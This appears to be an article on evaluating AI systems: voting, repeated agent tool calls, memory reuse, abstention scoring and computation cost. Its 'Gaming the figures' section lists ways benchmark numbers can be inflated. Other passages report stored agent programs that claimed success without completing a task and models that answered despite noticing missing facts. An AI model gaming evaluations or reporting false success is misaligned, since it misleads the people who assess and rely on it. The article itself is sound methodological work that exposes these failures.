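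Adding a second agent can help if it fails on different tasks from the first. *Pdb or Not to Be* (2026) extends pass@k to one run from each of k agents by multiplying their failure rates on each task and subtracting the result from 1. Suppose the first agent has a 60% chance of solving each task in half of a set and no chance on the rest, while the second has no chance on the first half and a 60% chance on each of the other tasks. One run of each agent solves 60% of the set on average, compared with 42% for two runs of the first agent.

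pass@k is the wrong measure for a user who can't afford any failures. Artificial Analysis scores AA-AnalystAgent, a test of data analysis with Python, by pass^5, which by the usual convention requires all five attempts to succeed. A model that is right 90% of the time on every task has a pass@5 of 99.999% and a pass^5 of 59%.

### When nobody can check the answers

Without a checker, a system has to choose among its answers in some other way, and majority voting is the most common. Voting can make the result worse. If a question has two possible answers and the model gives the right one 40% of the time, three votes produce the right majority with probability

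0.4³ + 3 × 0.4² × 0.6 = 35%

If a model answers a yes-or-no question several times independently and takes the majority answer, voting lowers its accuracy on questions it usually gets wrong. When each attempt has a 40% chance of being right, three votes give 35% accuracy and eleven give 25%. Three votes raise accuracy to 65% on questions where each attempt has a 60% chance. On a test with equal numbers of both kinds of question, three votes therefore triple the computation and leave accuracy at 50%.

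When a question has more than two possible answers, the right one wins a vote if it is the most common, even without a majority. Voting therefore helps a model that is right 40% of the time if its errors are scattered over many different answers, but hurts it if half of its attempts make the same mistake. Shared mistakes are probably common, since Steyvers and colleagues found that agreement among repeated answers overstated accuracy.

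When five votes decide between two answers, the result is settled once three agree. A model that gives the same answer 90% of the time reaches that point after 3.3 votes on average, so a system that always collects all five wastes about a third of them. Testers can calculate the wasted share from the order of the answers, without knowing which are right.

### Agents that repeat themselves

Agents can also repeat actions within a single attempt, such as rerunning a search, rereading a file or retrying a failed action. Estimates of how often this happens depend heavily on what counts as a repeat.

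*Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) counted repeated calls only when an agent called the same tool with exactly the same inputs on three or more turns in a row. This happened in 12.4% of one model's runs and 28.9% of another's. *MEMTRACK* (2025), which tests agents on simulated workplace platforms, used a language model to judge which calls were redundant, and about 20% were. Many of those repeats were far apart. One agent based on GPT-5 listed all its unread messages on its 11th call and again on its 23rd, which a rule about consecutive turns would miss.

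The highest figure comes from Ye, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *CARE-PO*. They examined 221 runs by two Qwen3.5 models on GAIA, a test of long tasks that need several tools, and judged that 68% of all tool calls could be removed without breaking the chain of evidence for the answer. These include searches that found nothing relevant and calls that could have been combined. Like the redundancy scores for written reasoning, this figure depends on hindsight, because an agent can't know that a search will find nothing until it runs the search.

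Their training experiment is better evidence that many of the calls were unnecessary. It rewarded models for using fewer calls, counted exact repeats twice, and gave no credit for calls saved by leaving out needed evidence. After training, each of the three model sizes had a low-effort and a high-effort setting. On GAIA, five of the six settings solved more tasks than the original model with fewer calls, and the sixth solved the same number with 59% fewer calls. But on four other sets of questions, the 9-billion-parameter model lost accuracy at both settings.

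#### Repeats and justified retries

Repeating an identical call isn't always a mistake, because the result may have changed. In *DeLoop*, Chen, Singh and colleagues (2026) count a repeat only if both the call and its result match an earlier step. *Stop Going in Circles* (2026) allows an agent to take the same action in the same state twice and counts it as a repeat from the third time. Even under this rule, repeats made up 48%, 88% and 77% of the steps in failed tasks on three benchmarks.

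Matching calls and results is easy to automate, but it gives the wrong verdict in some ordinary cases:

| The agent's second action | Same call and result? | Justified? |
|---|---|---|
| Runs a search of unchanged files that just found nothing | Yes | No |
| Checks again whether a long job has finished, and it hasn't | Yes | Usually |
| Reloads a page that timed out, and it now opens | No | Yes |
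| Reorders the words of a search and finds the same files | No | No |

A better criterion is whether anything that could affect the result has changed since the last call. Time has passed for the long job, but nothing has changed for the repeated search. Testers need to know the environment to apply this criterion. *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025) used a script to find repeated actions, then checked by hand that the environment hadn't malfunctioned. *MEMTRACK* also treats it as reasonable for an agent to ask for a few records and then for more, unless the increments are very small.

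Blocking repeated tool calls shows whether they were useful. Chen and colleagues tested this on CodeGym, where agents solve problems through long sequences of tool calls. When Qwen3-8B repeated a call exactly, they blocked it and returned the earlier result. The model solved 25.3% of tasks with the block and 25.1% without it, so the repeats had contributed almost nothing.

#### Why agents forget what they have done

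Qwen3-8B repeated itself in 29% of CodeGym runs when it had its full history, and in 57% when it had to summarize older steps to save space. To find out why, Chen and colleagues took 300 of these shortened histories and made a copy of each without the record of the latest call. The model immediately repeated the call 3% of the time with the record and 49% of the time without it.

Models can also repeat calls when the record hasn't been lost. In a quarter of the runs with summaries, the model repeated a call whose exact text was still in its context. To distinguish losing the record from failing to use it, a tester should run the same agent with its full history and with its normal summaries.

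Runs with repeats failed more often, 48% of the time compared with 12% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Hard tasks could cause both the repeats and the failures, so this comparison doesn't show how much harm the repeats did. Training gives a clearer answer. Chen and colleagues trained models to prefer the action that had eventually broken a loop over the action that continued it:

| Model | Runs with repeats | Tasks solved |
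|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 57% → 6% | 25% → 26% |
| Qwen3-32B | 39% → 13% | 38% → 45% |

After training, the smaller model used less than a third as many steps but solved only slightly more tasks, so most of its repeated steps had been unnecessary. For the larger model, repetition may also have caused some failures, although the training could have improved it in other ways.

Total token use is a poor substitute for these measurements. According to *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026), coding agents' token use varies widely between runs of the same problem, and varies more on problems that require more tokens. To control for difficulty, the study compares runs of the same problem that used few tokens with runs that used many, and tracks how often the agent reopened or edited the same files.

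### Where earlier work can be stored

After a system solves a task, useful information may remain with the provider, in the agent's own files, or in the model's weights.

The provider can also store input in a cache. For GPT-6 Astra, Artificial Analysis lists a 25% premium for input written to the cache and a 90% discount for input read from it. If an agent begins every task with the same 100,000 tokens, at $10 per million, those tokens cost $1.25 the first time and 10 cents after that, instead of $1 each time. Caching doesn't reduce the reasoning, because the model still has to work out its answer again.

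Published costs may not show how well an agent uses the cache. Artificial Analysis calculates costs from each model's typical rate of cached input rather than the rate in the test. This makes the figures more representative of normal use, but they leave out any savings specific to one run.

An agent can also avoid repeating its reasoning by saving notes or code. For example, it might write down where a company keeps its invoices, or store a program that fills in an expense form. Most tests of reuse concern this kind of memory.

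Training could put the same knowledge into the model's weights. An evaluation would then have to weigh the computation used on the second encounter against the computation used in training and any damage to the model's other abilities. The evidence that follows comes from agents whose weights stayed fixed, so it doesn't show whether learning in the weights would take less computation.

### Whether the second time is cheaper

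*GenericAgent* (2026) ran each of eight tasks three times with an agent that writes its own operating procedures. The later runs used 61% to 92% fewer tokens than the first, depending on the task, and most of the drop came by the second run.

*Generalizing Manipulation Skills with a Local Coding Agent* (2026) repeated 17 robot trials that had already succeeded. The second pass used about half the time, half the tool calls and a third of the output tokens. Some of the improvement could be luck, because the repeated trials included the slowest success on each task, and a faster run tends to follow an unusually slow one even without memory. Repeating the same tasks with an empty memory would show how much of the improvement came from luck.

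Individual results can be erratic. *Darwinian Memory* (2026) reports five rounds of the same tasks, including one that asks a phone agent to draw in a browser:

| Round | Succeeded | Seconds | Share of actions taken from memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | 227 | 0% |
| 2 | No | 280 | 58% |
| 3 | Yes | 112 | 7% |
| 4 | Yes | 496 | 36% |
| 5 | Yes | 155 | 67% |

This task was chosen for the paper because its results fluctuated, so it isn't typical. But it shows why a tester shouldn't measure savings by the share of actions taken from memory. It also shows why comparing the last round with the first can mislead, since the first attempt failed.

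#### The cost of storing a solution

Li's PreAct turns a successful run into a small program. To add a contact on a phone, for example, the program checks that the form is open, types the name, checks the screen again and continues. When the task comes up again, PreAct runs the program without calling a language model at each step and returns control to the agent if the screen isn't as expected. On website tasks, replaying a program was 8.5 to 13 times faster than solving the task again.

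Before keeping a program, PreAct resets the environment and runs the program once more to see whether it works. Creating and checking a program added 162% to the time of the original run on phone tasks and 217% on desktop tasks. The first run and its program therefore take 2.62 times as long as simply solving the task on the phone, and 3.17 times as long on the desktop. Even if replays were instant, they would save no time overall until the third encounter with a phone task or the fourth with a desktop task. This is inconsistent with Li's claim that the first repeat makes up for the added time.

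The whole cost of memory can reverse a comparison. Zhang, Li and Wang (2026), in *The RSI Tax*, gave agents a sequence of tasks and counted the tokens they spent on improving themselves as well as on the tasks. These are the results for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on 89 command-line tasks:

| Method | Accuracy | Tokens for tasks (millions) | Tokens for updates (millions) | Total (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
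| No memory | 69.7% | 185.6 | 0 | 185.6 |
| One short note, revised after failures | 78.7% | 214.4 | 0.3 | 214.7 |
| Meta-Harness, which rewrites the agent's control code | 77.5% | 184.1 | 578.5 | 762.6 |

Meta-Harness used more than three times as many tokens as the short note and solved one task fewer. It used most of those tokens to test possible changes on tasks it had already done. A tester who counted only the tokens for the tasks would miss this testing and conclude that Meta-Harness used the fewest tokens of the three.

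Across two models and two sets of tasks, the note raised accuracy by an average of 4.7 points and total tokens by 3.6%. It lowered the total in only one of the four combinations. Some tasks may have been related, but none were repeated, so the result doesn't contradict the large savings on exact repeats. It suggests that general lessons from past tasks improve accuracy more than they save computation.

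*EvoMemBench* (2026) reports the memory system's tokens and the agent's tokens as one total. *Metis* (2026) reports the resources used to build the memory separately from those used for each task, which is more useful because readers can divide the one-time amount by the number of tasks they expect to run.

#### Comparing memory with plain search

A memory system should also beat the simplest alternative, which is to keep the raw history and search it when a question arrives. *Memory Tax* (He, Zhoubian and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 memory systems with this search on three benchmarks, using three language models. The memory systems scored higher in only 9 of the 99 comparisons, and many cost much more.

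This is partly because summarizing and reorganizing a history can lose facts or make them harder to find. The benchmarks also contain many questions that a simple search can answer, which leaves little room for improvement. Results were more mixed when agents reused experience from earlier tasks. Some memory systems beat search on web tasks, where a short procedure can replace a long record of clicks, but several did worse on tasks with software tools.

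Most of these systems process the history before anyone asks a question. This shortens the wait for an answer, but some of the work will be for questions that never come. He and colleagues suggest predicting likely questions from a user's habits, but they don't test the idea. Suppose an agent spends 50,000 tokens preparing notes on a contract, and the notes save 5,000 tokens per question. The notes reduce total token use only if more than ten questions follow. A test of computing ahead should therefore include the preparation in the total and vary the number of questions.

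### When reuse gives the wrong answer

Memory can also make an agent quickly and consistently wrong. Li logged a stored program that filled in the contact form, pressed "Save" and reported success without creating a contact. Without the check before storage, such programs accumulated. The table shows the average change in the number of tasks solved from the first round to the second:

| Benchmark | With the check | Without the check |
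|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld, 15 phone tasks | +1.2 | −1.4 |
| OSWorld, 6 desktop tasks | +0.2 | −2.4 |
| WebArena, 12 website tasks | −4.0 | −5.75 |

All 48 unchecked replays on the website tasks gave wrong answers, yet they would have scored very well on a test that measured only speed. With the check, PreAct rejected most of the website programs, so it had nothing to replay for those tasks. Letting it solve them from scratch reduced the loss to one task.

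The check relied on the benchmark's own grader, which users don't have. The check also performed every action twice, which Li notes would be unsafe for a task such as charging a card. *EvoWeave* (2026) uses a fairer test, in which agents start with an empty memory, see the tasks in a fixed order and never receive the official scores.

Even a correct solution can become outdated. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a puzzle game in which the controls reverse between two levels. In all three runs, Claude Opus 5 carried the old direction into the next level. The belief was true when the model recorded it, so checking it then wouldn't have helped.

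*Experience Rot* (2026) tests for this by changing the environment while keeping an agent's experience the same, then observing whether the agent checks before it reuses what it knows. It cites a related benchmark, ProEvolve, on which records from earlier versions of an environment reduced tool calls but didn't raise success, and sometimes lowered it. *MemTransfer* (2026) also found that robots that did well from a familiar starting point could do much worse when conditions changed.

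Comparing runs with and without memory can show which effect is stronger. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) erased agents' memory partway through research tasks. On one task, GPT-5.5 had learned that an approach brought little improvement, but tried it again after its memory was erased. In other cases, memory led an agent to continue with a poor approach that it would have avoided if it had started fresh.

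### Tests that reset the system

Many benchmarks can't detect reuse because they reset the system between tasks. The tasks in AA-Briefcase form projects that last several simulated weeks, but Artificial Analysis runs each task independently, without the model's earlier submissions. Later tasks may come with standard versions of the earlier work instead. This is fairer for measuring capability, because one early mistake doesn't spoil the rest of the project. But an agent that could have learned the file layout in the first week has to find everything again in the second.

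The newer AA-Robotics-Sim, described in Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), deliberately lets models learn. Each model controls a simulated robot on tasks such as playing a melody on a toy piano or loading a dishwasher. The model gets five practice episodes per task, then attempts ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and details, keeping only the notes and code it wrote. GPT-6.2 Astra led with 71 points out of 100, ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 with 57.5.

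Changing the scenes prevents a model from scoring well by repeating its exact movements from practice. But a high score alone doesn't show that practice helped, because a capable model might do just as well without its notes. To check this, testers would need to run the same scenes without the notes. Each scored episode also starts from a fresh copy of the practice files, so the ten episodes don't show whether the model keeps using less computation as it gains experience.

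### A proposed repeated-task test

Each test described so far covers part of what a tester needs. *GenericAgent* repeats tasks exactly, Zhang and colleagues count the resources used for updates, and *COUNTERMEM* (2026) includes 60 pairs of tasks that look alike but differ in a condition that matters. The following design, which is a proposal rather than an established benchmark, combines these parts.

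1. Write 40 groups of related tasks. One group might start with the question of how much an office spent on travel in March. The exact repeat asks the same question with the same files. The near repeat asks about April, which needs the same method but has a different answer. The look-alike asks about March again after someone has added a corrected invoice to the files.
2. Put unrelated tasks between the members of a group, and vary the order so that the system can't learn when to expect a change. The correction has to be visible to an agent that looks for it.
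3. Run the whole sequence twice, once with memory kept and once with all notes, code and conversation history erased before every task. Repeat both runs several times, because costs vary so much by chance.
4. Record accuracy, and the cost of doing each task separately from the cost of storing and organizing memory. Record cached input too, because a provider's cache may survive when the tester erases the agent's files.
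5. For each kind of repeat, divide the cost of doing the task at the n-th encounter by the cost at the first. Use only groups that the system got right both times, and report the ratio only where overall accuracy hasn't fallen.

Suppose a system produces these results, where costs are averages per task and the system without memory costs 20 cents and gets 32 of 40 right every time:

| Encounter | Cost with memory | Right with memory | Cost ratio |
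|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20 cents, plus 4 cents for storing notes | 32 of 40 | |
| Exact repeat | 5 cents | 32 of 40 | 0.25 |
| Near repeat | 9 cents | 32 of 40 | 0.45 |
| Look-alike with a changed answer | 5 cents | 12 of 40 | Not reported |

For simplicity, the example assumes that right and wrong answers cost the same. The ratio of 0.25 shows a large saving on exact repeats, and the ratio of 0.45 shows that the system stored a useful method and not just old answers. If the exact repeat had cost the system without memory only 15 cents, then 5 of the 15 cents saved by the system with memory would have had nothing to do with memory.

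The ratio excludes the cost of storage because including it would make wasteful systems look better. Counting the 4 cents as part of the first encounter would lower the ratio for exact repeats from 0.25 to 0.21, and spending 40 cents on storage would lower it to 0.08. Calculating when storage pays for itself is more informative. Each exact repeat saves 15 cents, so 4 cents of storage is worthwhile if at least 27% of stored tasks come back once.

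The look-alikes show why cost comparisons require matching accuracy. With memory, the system spends 5 cents per task, so 40 tasks cost $2. It gets 12 right, at 17 cents per right answer. Without memory, each right answer costs 25 cents. The system with memory is therefore cheaper per right answer, although it gives 28 wrong answers instead of 8.

Suppose the same system now spends 2 cents checking whether the files have changed before it reuses anything. Exact repeats cost 7 cents instead of 5, and the ratio rises to 0.35. But on the look-alikes, the check detects the new invoice, and the system does the work again for 22 cents and gets 32 of 40 right. On a test with only exact repeats, the system would score worse with the check than without it.

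## Scoring abstention and computation together

At any point while working on a question, a system can answer, decline or continue. The best choice depends on both its chance of being right and how much computation continuing would take.

Suppose a system is 60% sure of its answer, a correct answer earns 1 point, and an error loses 3 (L = 3). Answering earns 0.6 − 3 × 0.4 = −0.6 points on average, and declining earns 0. The system could also check its answer with one more pass, which is equally likely to leave it 90% or 30% sure. It should then answer if it is 90% sure, for an expected 0.6 points, and decline if it is 30% sure, for 0. The expected score with the pass is therefore 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.30 points, before any deduction for computation. The system should run the pass if the deduction is 0.05 points, but decline straight away if it is 0.35.

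The rule is to continue when the expected gain in score exceeds the price of more work. The gain is the improvement over answering or declining now, whichever is better, so it depends on the error penalty:

| Error penalty (L) | Best choice without the pass | Expected score without the pass | Expected score after the pass | Value of the pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Answer | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 |
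| 1 | Answer | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 3 | Decline | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 9 | Decline | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At L = 0 the system would answer regardless of what the pass found, and at L = 9 even an answer with 90% confidence has an expected score of zero. The check is therefore useless at both values but valuable in between. A pass that might also find a better answer would be worth more.

The cost converts to points when divided by what a right answer is worth to the user. If a right answer is worth 20 cents, a pass that costs 1 cent is equivalent to 0.05 points.

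In *Knowing When to Quit*, Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026) study a simpler rule that stops a model as soon as its chance of finishing with a right answer falls below the reward for abstaining. They trained a small add-on network to estimate that chance from the model's internal activity at each token. On OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, Qwen2.5 got 43% right when it answered everything. When the rule stopped 90% of its attempts, 91% of the remaining answers were right, compared with 75% for the best alternative. The rule also saved at least 92% as many tokens as declining before the start would have.

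The simpler rule can stop too early because it ignores the chance to decline later. A penalty of L = 3 is equivalent to a reward of 0.75 for abstaining, so at 60% confidence the rule would stop, even if another pass lowered the score by only 0.05 points. Davidov and colleagues call the benefit the rule ignores the "option value of waiting". Their guarantee that their own rule does at least as well as a single check at a fixed point holds only if attempts that look bad before that point can't recover.

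### Continuing when a fact is missing

Once a system has established that a question lacks a necessary fact, more reasoning only adds cost. Fan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*, removed one number from each of 582 school mathematics problems and checked by hand that nobody could still solve them. These are the results for some of the models:

| Model | Tokens, complete problem | Tokens, number missing | Declined when number missing |
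|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1,226 | 3,246 | 16.5% |
| o3-mini | 384 | 1,516 | 23.7% |
| o1 | 348 | 838 | 55.7% |
| GPT-4o | 212 | 202 | 46.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 156 | 103 | 54.5% |

The three reasoning models wrote between 2.4 and 3.9 times as much when the number was missing, while one of the other two wrote slightly less and the other about a third less. Long reasoning didn't always prevent abstention, since o1 declined more often than any other model in the table.

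DeepSeek-R1 expressed doubt that the problem had a solution in 95.5% of its responses, on average at about the second of 54 steps. It then reread the question, guessed at what the user meant and usually gave an answer anyway. Rereading the question is sensible, since an early doubt doesn't prove that the model had established that something was missing. But fifty more steps are harder to justify when the final answer doesn't reflect the doubt.

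Newer studies of open models found the same pattern. Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, measured separately whether a model noticed the missing information and whether it declined. Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking noticed in 53% of its responses but declined in only 21%. They then trained it to judge first whether a question was answerable and to stop if it wasn't:

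| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | Unanswerable: declined | Unanswerable: tokens | Answerable: right | Answerable: tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 21% | 2,839 | 97.5% | 2,659 |
| With a prompt to check for missing facts | 66% | 960 | 94.0% | 1,440 |
| After training | 72% | 343 | 93.4% | 810 |

The training made the model decline about 5% of the answerable questions. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how often real questions lack a necessary fact. At L = 1, the trained model loses 2.9 points per 100 answerable questions and gains 51 per 100 unanswerable ones, so it scores higher overall if more than about 5% of questions are unanswerable. At L = 3, the break-even share is about 0.3%. The prompt achieved most of the improvement in abstention without training, so a tester should include it as a baseline.

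*Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* adds a comparison with people, who spent about as long on unanswerable questions as on answerable ones. The models reasoned for at least as long on the unanswerable ones, although they needed at most about the first quarter of that reasoning to identify the missing information. The comparison is reasonably fair because the models were told that information might be missing and that they should stop as soon as possible if so. Training with a penalty for reasoning after the missing information had been identified improved abstention by 14.7% on average and shortened the reasoning by 44%.

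Missing information also seems harder for models to handle than a contradiction. *Agent Planning Benchmark* (2026) found that models dealt with conflicting constraints in their instructions far better than with missing facts.

### Continuing when a problem is too hard

If a problem has an answer that the system hasn't found, continuing might still succeed, so a long failed attempt is weaker evidence of bad judgement. Du and colleagues found that OpenAI's models varied widely in how many tokens they used on the OckBench problems that models rarely solved, and often used many. They call this overthinking. But the test offered no credit for declining, so it shows what the models do by default, not how they respond to a penalty for using tokens.

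*Relay-Bench* (2026), which links problems from different fields into chains, has the same limitation. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 never abandoned a chain after failing to solve one part. That wastes computation if the final answer depends on the failed part, but the benchmark gave the models no reason to stop.

*Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (Wang, 2026) compared successful and failed attempts at the same visual puzzles to separate persistence from difficulty. People spent longer on successful attempts, while models wrote more on failed ones. One explanation is that people give up on unpromising attempts and models don't. But each model attempted each puzzle only once, so the comparison is between different models and doesn't show how one model's successes and failures on the same puzzle differ.

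At least one newer model has the opposite pattern. On the hardest third of the questions in *HyperLogic* (2026), a Chinese test of logical reasoning, Claude Opus 5 used a median of 73,400 tokens for right answers and 9,500 for wrong ones. Its wrong answers used less computation, but it may have stopped too soon, because more work might have made some of them right. A tester can't tell from length alone whether a system stopped too late or too soon.

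A better method is to stop a model at a chosen point and compare the results of answering there and of continuing. *VERS* (2026) did this on 387 questions, at the point where four trial answers in a row agreed. Answering immediately gave 49.4% accuracy. Continuing normally gave 53.2% and took another 2,388 tokens per question, or about 61,000 tokens (61 cents at $10 per million) for each additional right answer.

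Much of this extra reasoning was probably unnecessary. A method that steers the model by editing explanations of its internal activity reached 53.0% accuracy with only 588 extra tokens, at a cost of about 16 cents for each additional right answer. A user who values a right answer at 30 cents should therefore pay for the shortened reasoning but not for normal reasoning. Correcting a wrong answer is worth more under an error penalty. At L = 3, it raises the score by 4 points instead of 1.

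Agents face the same choice when they can gather information before acting, for example by testing a program before submitting it. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (2026) reports that agents didn't choose optimally even in simple settings with stated penalties, whether they were prompted or trained with reinforcement learning. Giving them an explicit estimate of their uncertainty improved their choices, which suggests that part of the difficulty is estimating the odds.

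### What a second answer is worth

The mitigation that Kalai and colleagues tested on SimpleQA, in which a model abstains if two of its answers disagree, takes three calls instead of one because a third call compares the two answers. The published scores do not adjust for this extra computation.

At L = 1 the mitigation raised GPT-5's score from 0.18 to 0.30. The two extra calls are therefore worthwhile only if they cost less than 0.12 points together, or 0.06 each. The whole experiment cost $2,778.56, which works out at roughly a cent per call, including grading. If every model's calls cost a cent, the break-even values are:

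| Model | Gain at L = 1 | Most that each extra call can cost | Worthwhile if a right answer is worth more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.12 points | 0.06 points | 17 cents |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.09 points | 0.045 points | 22 cents |
| Grok 4 | 0.04 points | 0.02 points | 50 cents |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.03 points | 0.015 points | 67 cents |

The real prices differed between models, so the last column is only a rough guide. For comparison, stating the scoring rule raised GPT-5's score by 0.13 points while adding only a few dozen input tokens.

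A cheaper version could achieve the same result. If the first reply is "I don't know", the system can skip the other two calls, because it will abstain whatever the second reply is. A simple program can also recognize two identical short answers without a third call. A fair test would compare the mitigation with other ways of spending the same money, such as a higher effort setting.

### A report card

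The table gives results for three invented systems on the same 1,000 questions. Output tokens cost $10 per million for all three, and scores are in points per 100 questions.

| | System X | System Y | System Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort setting | Low | Medium | Max |
| Accuracy | 70% | 64% | 78% |
| Coverage | 100% | 70% | 90% |
| Accuracy when answering | 70% | 91% | 87% |
| Score at t = 50% (L = 1) | 40 | 58 | 66 |
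| Score at t = 75% (L = 3) | −20 | 46 | 42 |
| Score at t = 90% (L = 9) | −200 | 10 | −30 |
| Calibration error (ECE), with guesses on declined questions | 20 points | 4 points | 9 points |
| Output tokens per question | 600 | 2,000 | 12,000 |
| Cost per right answer | 0.9 cents | 3.1 cents | 15.4 cents |

System Z is the most accurate, System Y makes the fewest errors and System X is the cheapest. To choose between them, a user needs to know what a right answer is worth, how much harm an error does and what the computation costs. The net value of each system is

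value of a right answer × (right − L × wrong) − cost of computation

These are the results per 100 questions for four possible users:

| Use | Value of a right answer | L | System X | System Y | System Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting quiz answers that an editor checks | $0.10 | 0 | **$6.40** | $4.40 | −$4.20 |
| Answering routine customer questions | $1 | 1 | $39.40 | **$56.00** | $54.00 |
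| Finding facts for a market report | $10 | 1 | $399.40 | $578.00 | **$648.00** |
| Checking drug doses | $10 | 9 | −$2,000.60 | **$98.00** | −$312.00 |

Each system is the best choice for some user. The customer service firm and the market researcher have the same error penalty but should choose different systems, because System Z's extra right answers justify its extra cost only when a right answer is worth more than $1.25.

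The table also gives declined questions a value of zero. Suppose instead that the customer service firm passes them to an employee who answers them correctly at a cost of 40 cents each. Declining is then worth 60 cents, and the answering threshold rises from 50% to 80%. System Y's lead over System Z grows from $2 to $14 per 100 questions, because System Y declines more often and its answers are more reliable.

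### How much could be luck

A high penalty makes a score much noisier, because a few extra errors change it a great deal. The variance of the score on one question is

share right + L² × share wrong − (average score)²

For System Y at L = 9, the per-question variance is 0.64 + 81 × 0.06 − 0.10² = 5.49. With 1,000 questions, the standard error is √(5.49/1,000) = 0.074, or 7.4 points per 100 questions. The 95% margin is about twice that, so System Y's score is 10 ± 15. The test therefore can't show that System Y is better than declining every question, which the drug-dose user would be relying on. At L = 1, the margin is only about 4 points.

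OckBench has 200 questions. On a test of that size, System Y's margin of error at L = 1 would be about 8 points, as large as the gap between it and System Z. Comparing two systems question by question usually reduces the uncertainty, because many of the same questions are hard for both. Kalai and colleagues used this kind of paired comparison on SimpleQA.

### Abstention by language or group

An average abstention rate can hide a system that is much less useful to some people. If a system declines 20% of English questions and 50% of Swahili ones, its overall rate on a test that is 95% English and 5% Swahili is 21.5%. Ravikumar therefore proposes reporting abstention separately by language and by group, and points out that four recent proposals and tests that give credit for abstention don't do this.

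A higher abstention rate for one group can be fair. A system that knows less about medicine in Swahili should decline more medical questions in Swahili. The concern is that a system might decline more often for one group even when the questions are equally hard. To tell these cases apart, Ravikumar recommends comparing the accuracy of the system's answers across groups on questions of matched difficulty.

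That comparison helps, but it covers only the questions the system chose to answer. Making the system guess on the declined questions gives more direct evidence. Here are two possible explanations for the Swahili rate:

| | English | Swahili: knows less | Swahili: too cautious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declined | 20% | 50% | 50% |
| Right when answering | 90% | 90% | 95% |
| Right when guessing on declined questions | 20% | 20% | 57% |
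| Right if made to answer everything | 76% | 55% | 76% |

The cautious system can answer as many questions in Swahili as in English, but it withholds many answers that are more likely right than wrong, which it should have given at L = 1. If the system instead knows less in Swahili, it is right to decline, and the remedy is to improve its knowledge of the language. Testers can match difficulty by translating the same questions and having fluent speakers check the translations. They also need enough questions in each language, since with 50 in Swahili, an abstention rate of 50% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points.

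### Gaming the figures

A developer can improve any one of these figures without making the system more useful:

| Figure | How to game it | What exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Guess on every question | Scores with an error penalty |
| Coverage | Replace abstentions with guesses | Accuracy when answering |
| Accuracy when answering | Answer only the easiest questions | Coverage |
| Score at one threshold | Train for that threshold | Scores at thresholds the developer didn't expect |
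| Calibration error | State the average accuracy every time | Discrimination, or a Brier score beside its constant-confidence baseline |
| Output tokens | Use a larger model that writes less | Cost and time |
| Cost per right answer | Cut prices temporarily before a test | Token counts and the date of the prices |
| Effort setting | Take accuracy from max and cost from low | All figures from the same run |

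A developer could also make a system appear more efficient by causing long attempts to fail instead of finishing with wrong answers, because OckBench leaves the tokens from failed runs out of the average. Suppose System Z used 100,000 tokens on each of 50 questions before timing out. Leaving those runs out would cut its average from 12,000 tokens to about 7,400, although the customer would still pay for those tokens. Du and colleagues publish the token counts and the reason each run ended, so others can check for this.

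### One score or several

A single score is convenient, but it weights errors and computation in a way that many users won't agree with. OckScore has no penalty for wrong answers, so it can favour quick guessing. With no reasoning effort, GPT-5.5 got 26% of OckBench right using 260 tokens per question. On the science questions it wrote nine tokens on average, barely enough to state an answer. Its OckScore of 25.7 put it just ahead of MiniMax-M2.5, which got 44.5% right but used 57,346 tokens. A system that declined every question without using any tokens would score 0, which is higher than the −3.9 scored by Qwen3.5-9B, which got 21.5% right.

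OckScore also penalizes each extra token less when a model already uses many, because the penalty is logarithmic. One more right answer offsets about 10 × (T + 10,000) extra tokens, where T is the model's average per question. That is about 147,000 tokens for GPT-5.5 at medium effort and 936,000 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Customers, by contrast, normally pay as much for the millionth token as for the first.

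*Certainty-Guided Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) reports accuracy, token efficiency and a score that penalizes errors as three separate measures. Its largest error penalty is 1, which is too low for users who need more than 50% confidence.

A developer who chooses the weights can easily manipulate even a well-designed combined score. The developers of Systems X, Y and Z could each publish a ranking with their own system first by changing only the value of a right answer and the error penalty. Fixed weights, such as those of the Intelligence Index, prevent this but still suit only some users.

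A public benchmark should therefore publish the separate figures as its main result, along with the outcome, token count and cost for every question. It can add a calculator that applies the net-value formula to the costs a reader enters. But an organization choosing one system for one job needs a single number, and it should set its own value for a right answer and penalty for an error before it sees the results.
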